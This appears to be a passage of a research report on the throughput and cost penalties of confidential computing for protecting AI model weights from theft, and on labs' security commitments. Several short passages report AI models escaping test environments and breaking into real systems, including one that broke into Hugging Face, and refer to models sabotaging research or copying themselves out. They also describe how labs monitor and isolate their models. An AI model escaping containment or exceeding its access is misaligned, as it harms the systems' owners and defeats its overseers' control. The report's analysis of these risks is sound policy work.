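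| *TokTier*, coding without a human | Not given; about 3,800 new characters | Not given | 94.2% |

These traces are only a rough guide to automated research. Waiting for the human took up 92% of the time in the TraceLab sessions, and research agents wouldn't have those waits. But they would have to wait for experiments, which can run for hours. Even in ordinary coding, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of all tool time.

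Research agents would also leave a fleet with less spare capacity. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, requests on weekday nights fell to 18% of the daytime level. A fleet with such quiet periods can offset part of a penalty by moving less urgent work into them. Agents that work around the clock leave no quiet periods, so every percentage point of lost throughput reduces output.

### The nearest benchmarks disagree

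None of the Hopper and Blackwell benchmarks combines a long cached context, a short new input and a short answer. The closest benchmarks each match part of this pattern, and they show losses ranging from none to large.

| Test | What resembles an agent | What differs | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Amount of new work per request | Random prompts, no long cached context | Throughput 14.4% lower |
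| Eight B200s, 32,768 tokens in, 2,048 out | Long context | Long answers, whole prompt processed afresh | No measurable loss |
| Eight B200s, 32,000 tokens in, 256 out, expert parallelism | Long context and short answers | Whole prompt processed afresh | Throughput 1.9% lower |
| One B300, cache restored from CPU memory | Reuse of a stored cache | Very small model | Time to first token 131% longer |

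The test with 1,024 tokens in and 256 out most closely matches a server's work on a typical agent request. Protection added time mainly once per request, and agents make many requests. Producing a million tokens takes about 4,700 requests at 214 tokens each, but fewer than 500 at the 2,048 tokens used in Asad and Grunseid's main test.

In the short-answer test, each of 32 simultaneous requests took about 4.8 seconds without protection and 5.6 with it. In Zheng and colleagues' trace, the median time from one request to the next in a tool loop was 8.3 seconds. An extra 0.8 seconds would lengthen that interval by about 10%.

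A long cached context should reduce the percentage loss. The GPU has to read the cache at every step, so decoding takes longer, while the time that protection adds per request may stay the same. If the unprotected requests took twice as long, the 14.4% penalty would fall to about 8%. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that decoding dominates the agents' running time when caching is effective. Patched software has also removed most of the delay that protection added to decoding, which is another reason to expect a penalty below 14%.

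A loss of 5 to 15% is therefore a reasonable guess for a model split over eight GPUs with patched software, provided the caches stay in GPU memory. A model that fits on one GPU would probably lose less.

To replace this guess with a measurement, someone would have to replay an agent trace on the same Blackwell server with protection on and then off. The test would need a large model, patched software, realistic pauses for tool calls, and more caches than the GPUs can hold. It should report how long whole tasks take as well as tokens per second, because small delays add up over a task with hundreds of requests.

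### Keeping the caches in GPU memory

Keeping caches during pauses for tools takes up memory while the model is idle. In Microsoft's Deep Research trace, the model was working for only 5.6% of the time its caches would have to stay in memory. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that sessions in three other applications also spent far more time idle than running.

Arya and colleagues estimate cache sizes from the published design of Llama-2-70B, which stores about 328 KB per token. A context of 119,000 tokens would then take up 39 GB, so even an otherwise empty B200 could hold only four such contexts. Newer designs can need much less memory per token. Dean's estimate of the number of copies is also sensitive to context length. If contexts averaged 119,000 tokens instead of 20,000, the memory he sets aside for caches would hold only a sixth as many copies.

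A server that runs out of GPU memory can move a cache to CPU memory, but confidential computing slows copying between the two more than any other copying. At the B300's measured speeds, returning 39 GB to a single GPU would take 0.7 seconds without confidential computing and 3.5 seconds with it. If eight GPUs each loaded an eighth of the cache over their own connections, the times would be about 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. Even the smaller difference matters when half the requests in a tool loop start within 8.3 seconds of the previous one.

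Better cache management could speed up agents more than protection slows them down. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) used information about the running tool to predict which caches an agent would need soonest. This reduced evictions by a factor of 2 to 2.6, and agents finished their sessions up to 3.5 times as fast as with standard vLLM.

Arya and colleagues simulated compressing idle caches instead of discarding them, on a server with a tenth of the memory needed to keep every cache in its busiest hour. When the server discarded the least recently used caches, 63% of Deep Research calls had to process their context again, compared with 13.6% when it compressed those caches to 4 bits per value. Compression looks especially useful on a protected server because it avoids the slow transfer to CPU memory, but they did not test whether it made the model's answers worse.

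Routing also affects how much context the server can reuse. When consecutive Deep Research calls went to the same deployment (a group of machines serving the model), the server reused 89% of the context, compared with 29% when the next call went to another deployment in the same region. For a context of 119,000 tokens, switching deployments would mean reprocessing about 84,000 tokens instead of 13,000. Keeping each agent on one deployment matters more in a hardened fleet, because confidential mode blocks the fastest way of moving a cache between servers.

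### From a penalty to a delay

A lab's computing power grows over time, so a protected fleet eventually reaches the output that an unprotected one would have had earlier. If capacity multiplies by G each year and security reduces throughput by a fraction p, the delay in years is −ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(G). If capacity triples each year, a 3% penalty causes a delay of about 10 days, and a 30% penalty causes a delay of about four months.

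Recent growth has often been faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Dean forecasts that the leading company's computing power will grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a factor of 2.6 a year for computing capacity in general, based on chip sales.

| Throughput penalty | Delay if capacity grows 4 times a year | Delay if it grows 2.6 times a year |
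|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 4 days | 6 days |
| 5.4% | 15 days | 21 days |
| 14.4% | 41 days | 59 days |
| 30% | 94 days | 136 days |

The calculation assumes that growth is steady, the penalty is constant, the lab can protect new machines as well as it protects the old ones, and the research copies' share of computing power stays the same. Growth may slow, which would lengthen the delays. According to clawdbytes, keeping up a fourfold pace would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from $1 trillion in 2027. If capacity grew by only 50% a year, the 5.4% penalty would cause a delay of 50 days.

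These are delays in reaching a given output of tokens, not delays in research. A fleet that grows fourfold each year stays 15 days behind, but research falls further behind the longer it is slowed, because progress accumulates. With the powers used above, 5.4% fewer copies would slow research by 2.2 to 3.8%, or 8 to 14 days for each year under protection. With 30% fewer copies, the lab would lose 49 to 81 days a year.

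Feedback could make the loss larger. In Forethought's model, better software increases the amount of research labour, which improves the software further, so a slower start also slows later progress. Limits on experiments reduce the loss, because a lab whose agents are mostly waiting for results could lose some of their output with little effect on its progress.

### Fleets with several kinds of chip

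All these estimates assume that the whole fleet can run the protected model, but many labs use several kinds of chip. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the Substack writer elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom. Her survey found that, of the accelerators at the leading US labs, only NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to have confidential computing on the chip itself.

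| Chip | Protection in early 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Confidential mode and attestation on the GPU | Limited protection from physical attacks |
| AMD Instinct | Can join a confidential virtual machine through TDISP | No protected area of its own, so it relies on the CPU and the connection |
| Google TPU | Secure boot on the newest version, confidential virtual machines on the CPU | No confidential computing on the chip |
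| Amazon Trainium | Nitro isolation, and attestation before the weights are decrypted | No equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode on the chip |

The survey draws partly on what a Google representative told a workshop in October 2025, and the manufacturers may have added features since. It also treats memory encryption as an important difference, although the H100 does not encrypt its memory either. A chip's ability to block access by its host and prove which software it runs matters more.

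It is unclear whether specialised fast-inference chips offer anything comparable. Dean lists Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a silicon wafer, as having more than 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a B200 but only 44 GB of memory. A 1,000 GB model would need at least 23 of them, so a lab would also have to protect the links between them. Such chips produce tokens very quickly, so even a small fixed delay per step would reduce their speed by a large fraction.

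Chips that cannot host the protected model can still do other work. Thiergart and colleagues place training, fine-tuning and inference on protected models inside the weight enclaves, but let the experiments that agents design run outside them. Dean forecasts that in late 2027, 6% of computing power will go to research copies, about 20% to generating training data, 20% to training and 35% to experiments. If the first three involve protected models, the enclaves need about 46% of the fleet.

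NVIDIA's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. A lab whose fleet had the same share of NVIDIA chips could fit all the work that needs enclaves inside them and use its other chips for experiments and customers. It would lose some flexibility but little output. If only 25% of its fleet could host protected models, it would have room for just over half of the enclave work. It would have to do less of that work, run some of it with weaker protection, or replace chips.

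In the worst case, a lab has no use for its other chips and loses 40% of its capacity. With growth of fourfold a year, that would set it back by about four and a half months, compared with 15 days for a 5.4% penalty. In a mixed fleet, the choice of chips can therefore matter far more than the slowdown on each protected GPU.

Fast growth makes this easier to correct. If a lab's fleet grows fourfold in a year, today's chips will make up only a quarter of it. If every chip added from now on could host the protected model, at least three quarters of the fleet could do so by then. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so those labs would have to write the requirement into their next contracts. The available chips may not meet it, since shipments of Google's TPUs from Broadcom doubled in one quarter of 2026, to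 the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

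## Would developers in a race accept these costs?

Developers would probably accept a throughput penalty of about 5%, since Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted more burdensome safety measures in 2026. Full protection against the most capable states is harder to justify commercially. It would also occupy scarce engineers, slow software changes and, under the SL5 draft, keep the protected model away from customers. Anthropic says it cannot commit unconditionally even to SL4, the level below.

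### A few percent against the whole lead

With patched software, a lab that cannot buy more machines would lose 8 to 14 days of research a year. A rival that steals the weights could skip months of work and start running its own copies of the model as soon as it has the hardware.

Thiergart adds sabotage to the risks. She argues that once models do much of the work of AI research, progress could speed up so sharply that a lab sabotaged at that point might never catch up. Attestation and restricted operator access make a running model harder to alter as well as to copy, so hardening reduces the risk of both sabotage and theft. Thiergart also warns that a thief can remove the safety training from stolen weights.

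Part of the spending also protects a lab against its own models. According to Thiergart and colleagues, defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a misaligned model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. A lab that isolates its servers to contain its models has therefore already paid for some of its protection against theft.

### Scarce chips and scarcer engineers

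Security measures burden a lab more when it is short of machines and people. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and that the company, in its securities filing, attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. A company in that position would have to buy even more capacity at high prices to make up for throughput lost to security, or accept less output.

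Developers also have a limited number of security engineers. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed a study of how its work would run under extreme security, including isolated networks, from 15 May to 30 September. It did so because it wanted the same resources for a long list of more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the one to two years in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

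Thiergart, who supports SL5, accepts part of this objection. She says that the extreme separation of information common in government programmes would reduce productivity at AI labs too much to be practical, that US security clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how sudden isolation delayed research. OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Weeks later, a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier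 research", and the delays came from stopped work rather than slower token generation.

### Waiting for rivals or a government

Anthropic has most clearly taken the view that a developer should not have to act alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses to put protections in place while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

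The argument applies well to theft, because a thief can choose the least protected lab. Suppose three labs have equally good models, and a state has an independent 10% chance each year of stealing from each one. The state then has a 27% chance each year of getting at least one model. If one lab makes theft impossible, that chance falls only to 19%, and it falls less if the state redirects its effort to the other two labs.

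A shared rule would also keep the penalty from putting any one lab behind its competitors, as would happen if that lab accepted the penalty alone. All the labs under the rule would still lose time against a foreign lab outside it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he thinks one company's example can lead others to improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how rivals became interested in Anthropic's practices after losing job candidates to it. If that effect is strong, the first lab to harden its fleet gets some benefit in return for the lost throughput and added latency.

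### A break-even test

Protection is worth buying when it costs less per year than the loss from a theft multiplied by the reduction in the yearly chance of theft. For example, if a theft would cost $10 billion and protection lowers the yearly chance from 5% to 3%, it is worth up to $200 million a year.

A lab that spends $40 billion a year on computing, about Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, would pay about $140 million a year to make up for a 5.4% penalty on the research copies alone. That would rise to $600 million if the lab also protected the generation of training data. With a 30% penalty, protecting both would cost $4.5 billion a year. These estimates use the shares of computing power that Dean forecasts.

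The company's value is one reference point for the size of the loss. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, give Anthropic's valuation at its stock market launch as $1.5 trillion. A theft that reduced this by 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion. The table shows how many percentage points protection would have to take off the yearly chance of theft for a loss of that size, for a loss of $1 billion (a thief who never competes for customers), and for a loss of 10% of the company's value.

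| Yearly cost of protection | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $15 billion | Loss of $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 million | 14 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| $600 million | 60 | 4 | 0.4 |
| $4.5 billion | Never pays | 30 | 3 |

These costs exclude buildings, guards and engineers' time, but the cost is still the best known of the three inputs. On patched software, it varies by a factor of about four in the table, while the assumed loss varies by a factor of 150. The reduction in the chance of theft is even harder to estimate, because a state that steals weights has strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

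How much securing the inference servers lowers the chance of theft depends heavily on the rest of the lab's security. Suppose a thief can reach the weights through the inference servers, the training cluster or an insider, and each route has an independent 4% chance of succeeding each year. The total chance of theft is then 11.5% a year. Closing off the inference servers completely lowers it to 7.8%, which is worth about $550 million a year if a theft costs $15 billion. But if the thief then tries harder elsewhere and the other two chances rise to 5.5% each, the total is 10.7%, and closing off the servers is worth only about $125 million a year.

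A lab that thieves could break into by other routes may therefore be right to close those first, as Anthropic decided to do in May 2026. Hardened inference becomes much more valuable once those routes are closed, because a thief can no longer bypass it.

### Counting in days instead of dollars

A lab in a close race may care more about its lead than about money. The same test can be applied in days. Protection is worthwhile if it delays the lab by fewer days each year than the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by the days of lead a theft would erase. The table assumes that the lab cannot buy extra machines and that a theft erases its whole lead over the thief.

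| Lead over the thief | Fall in yearly chance of theft needed, 5.4% penalty | Fall needed, 30% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 27 to 47 points | Never pays |
| 180 days | 4 to 8 points | 27 to 45 points |
| 365 days | 2 to 4 points | 13 to 22 points |

A short lead makes protection much harder to justify. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic will probably end up with a lead of less than a month. If its lead over the state most likely to steal from it were also that short, and Anthropic cared only about its position in the race, it would have little reason to accept even a small penalty. However, theft destroys a lab's lead over the thief, and a lab that is a month ahead of another American company can be much further ahead of a state's own developers.

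The calculation treats a lost lead as temporary. If Thiergart is right that a setback during rapid automated research could be permanent, the number of days greatly understates the loss. But a thief still needs computing power and research know-how to keep up, so the developer may rebuild some of its lead after a theft.

### Losses that fall on others

A developer may reject protection that would be worthwhile for society, because it does not bear the full loss from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $15 billion and everyone else $150 billion, through cyberattacks, weapons or a shift in military power. If protection costs $600 million a year and lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point, it saves society as a whole an expected $1.65 billion, but only $150 million of that goes to the developer, so the developer would decline it.

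The gap could be wider in practice. If an intelligence agency copies a model and uses it in secret, the developer still has the weights and can keep selling access to its customers. A theft that nobody has noticed also does not affect the developer's share price.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. *The end of voluntary pauses*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reported that the new version dropped the promise to pause.

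Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that can automate AI research, the policy recommends that the industry protect against even users and thieves backed by leading states, and says this would probably mean security roughly at SL4. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes central logs of AI development and research projects on extreme security, but does not specify a security level.

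In a filing of 10 November 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic says it already considers this threshold met, based on the progress it expects and not on what current models have shown. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the filing concerns the company's overall progress and the earlier statement concerns a single model.

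Version 3.4 of the policy, in force from July 2026, also has commitments that depend on competitors. "Highly capable" here means meeting the policy's definition of being able to automate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while it has a significant lead |
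| All competitors with such models can strongly argue that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

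Hardening is hardest to justify commercially in a close race with a careless rival, and Anthropic has left itself free to decide whether to do it in that case. Its promise to copy a competitor's better protection could still help hardened inference spread. The promise applies only when the measure is affordable, so it would be harder to avoid if the documented performance penalty were 5% rather than 30%.

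Anthropic weakened a more specific commitment, its ASL-3 security standard, in May 2025. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it did not require protection against any sophisticated insider or any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger from models able to do AI research was sabotage by the models themselves, not theft. It gave theft much more weight in 2026, when it recommended SL4 for such models.

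Anthropic's security plans now appear in a separate roadmap, which it describes as public goals, not hard commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises a good argument for its decisions but judges for itself whether the argument is good. Anthropic provides for outside reviewers in some cases, but its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, with approval from the board and the company's trust when the argument relies heavily on what competitors do.

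### What OpenAI has promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI promises to reduce the risks sufficiently before deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that High ability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical abilities.

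The framework also has a clause about competitors. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, told the magazine that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that any adjustment must not increase the overall level of risk.

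That condition is easier to meet for safeguards on a public release than for security. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, releasing a second may add little risk. But leaving weights poorly protected still gives a state another chance to steal them, unless it already has access to the competitor's weights.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after finding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

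### What the companies say they run

Anthropic has studied confidential computing, but its published plans focus more on other measures. The 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out principles and does not describe Anthropic's own fleet. *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's roadmap, shows that the candidate projects in February 2026 included an analysis of using confidential computing throughout model research and development. By April, the company had chosen two others: a prototype of a highly secure research environment and a way to prove which weights produced an output.

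By October 2026, Anthropic had built prototype isolated environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", a clear change from its doubts in May. It had not focused on the matching physical security, and its update gives no figure for the productivity loss. That figure would be more useful than another GPU benchmark because it would include delays to staff.

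The second project led to a prototype that runs on Anthropic's production servers and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic. These measures help detect a tampered model but do not stop a thief from copying the weights.

OpenAI's August 2026 measures mainly keep its models from reaching other systems. They include stronger sandboxes, network isolation, fewer standing privileges and continuous testing. Some also make it harder for outsiders to reach the weights, but none encrypts the weights while a model runs.

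Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered cloud customers some form of confidential computing on the CPU in 2025, so lack of supply does not explain why a developer would go without it. Protection on the AI chip itself is harder to get for a lab that relies on several manufacturers.

### Costs they have already accepted

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models is the closest comparison to a throughput penalty. Detectors check every token a monitored model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. On a fleet of fixed size, this would cut the throughput of the monitored work by about 17%, about three times a 5.4% penalty. OpenAI requires monitoring when its most capable models use tools in training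 or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. A research fleet with a 5.4% penalty would lose about two weeks in a year or more, though the pause did not stop all of OpenAI's research.

Anthropic accepted a longer delay in November 2026. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed the public release of its latest model by six weeks and limited employees' use of it. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that it delayed training by at least six weeks. If research did stop for that long, the lab would lose as much time as it would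 over three to five years with a 5.4% penalty. A delay that affected only customers would reduce revenue but hardly slow research.

Limits on internal use are more relevant to a fleet of AI researchers, because they reduce the work a lab gets from its best model. Anthropic also plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. With three new models a year, these delays could total six weeks a year.

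In an earlier case, Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons, according to Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*).

These decisions show that a developer in a race will sometimes give up a few weeks. They are weaker evidence that developers would accept delays to prevent theft. Both companies acted after a summer in which models from several developers escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into real systems, so the danger was public and the companies could be blamed for it. A secret theft by a state creates no such pressure. CyberScoop also reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it, and that he meant the pause to encourage others to call for a wider one.

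### The six-month option

The SL5 Task Force tries to reduce the conflict between security and speed by letting labs postpone most of the burden. A lab would pay early for buildings and chip features, and accept slower operation only when it judged the threat serious enough. The draft standard's target for switching to SL5 is six months, while the Task Force's page gives three to six.

Thiergart and colleagues write that their workshops considered competitive pressure and the need for fast innovation, and they invite evidence that could change the requirements. In the draft's acknowledgments, they list security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former one from Google DeepMind, but note that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsement. Their listing also does not commit any of the three companies to adopting the requirements.

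Waiting could save a lab a lot of money. If preparation cost $100 million a year and full operation cost $600 million a year, a lab that prepared for two years before switching would save $1 billion compared with one that switched at once.

However, six months is long enough for a lab whose computing power grows fourfold a year to double it. Anthropic's roadmap of 19 October 2026 described AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research as plausible "as soon as early 2027", and three weeks later the company determined that it had met its threshold. A lab that waited until then to start would remain exposed until the following spring. The option is also not ready, since the Task Force is working towards 2028 or 2029.

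### Protecting only the strongest model

A lab can reduce the cost by hardening only the part of its fleet that runs its most dangerous models. Under the SL5 draft, each organisation sets the ability thresholds above which a model needs SL5 protection, and only those models have to run in a weight enclave. At a 5.4% penalty, protecting all of a $40 billion computing budget would cost about $2.3 billion a year, while protecting only the research copies and the generation of training data would cost $600 million.

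The largest cost may then be lost sales, because a lab could not sell access to a model that exists only on the draft's isolated network. Fortune put Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If keeping its best model in-house reduced that revenue by 10%, Anthropic would lose $1.7 billion a quarter, more than ten times the cost of the throughput penalty.

Unlike full isolation, ordinary confidential computing lets customers send requests to a protected server. A lab could use it for the models it sells and reserve full isolation for a model it has not released. The strictest protection would then cover a model during the months when it is furthest ahead of rivals' models. This suits a lab that already delays its releases, but works poorly for one that needs to sell each model immediately to pay for the next.

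Choosing the threshold is also a weak point, because the draft lets the lab decide whether a model falls below it. A lab under pressure has a reason to decide that its best-selling model falls just below.

### Government rules and incentives

A government could make protection cheaper, require it, or make theft more costly for the developer. Thiergart suggests offering access to cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building rules, to developers that meet a security level. She also proposes public funding and test attacks by intelligence agencies. A lab short of power could value extra electricity more than money, because running more machines could offset the performance penalty. Her draft standard says labs may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to screen staff, because private background checks may not be enough against a state.

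The law already covers some security practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. California requires developers to document how they manage catastrophic risks, and the European code covers adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Such rules make developers explain their choices, but a lab can comply without reaching SL5.

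Congress is considering a similar bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi) describes it as a federal version of state laws that require public safety frameworks and incident reports. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that such a law count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident. This rule could partly correct the problem of losses that fall on others, because a developer would have to report any theft it knew about, but it would not help with thefts the developer never discovers.

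A stronger rule would make security a condition of further progress. According to CyberScoop, Amodei favours blocking the training and deployment of new models until developers have matching safeguards, and suggests that Congress let a federal centre decide when a pause is needed. He prefers this to limiting the computing power used for AI research because it rewards companies for building safer technology. If such a rule covered protection against theft, a lab would have a strong reason to accept a 5% penalty, since otherwise it could not train its next model.
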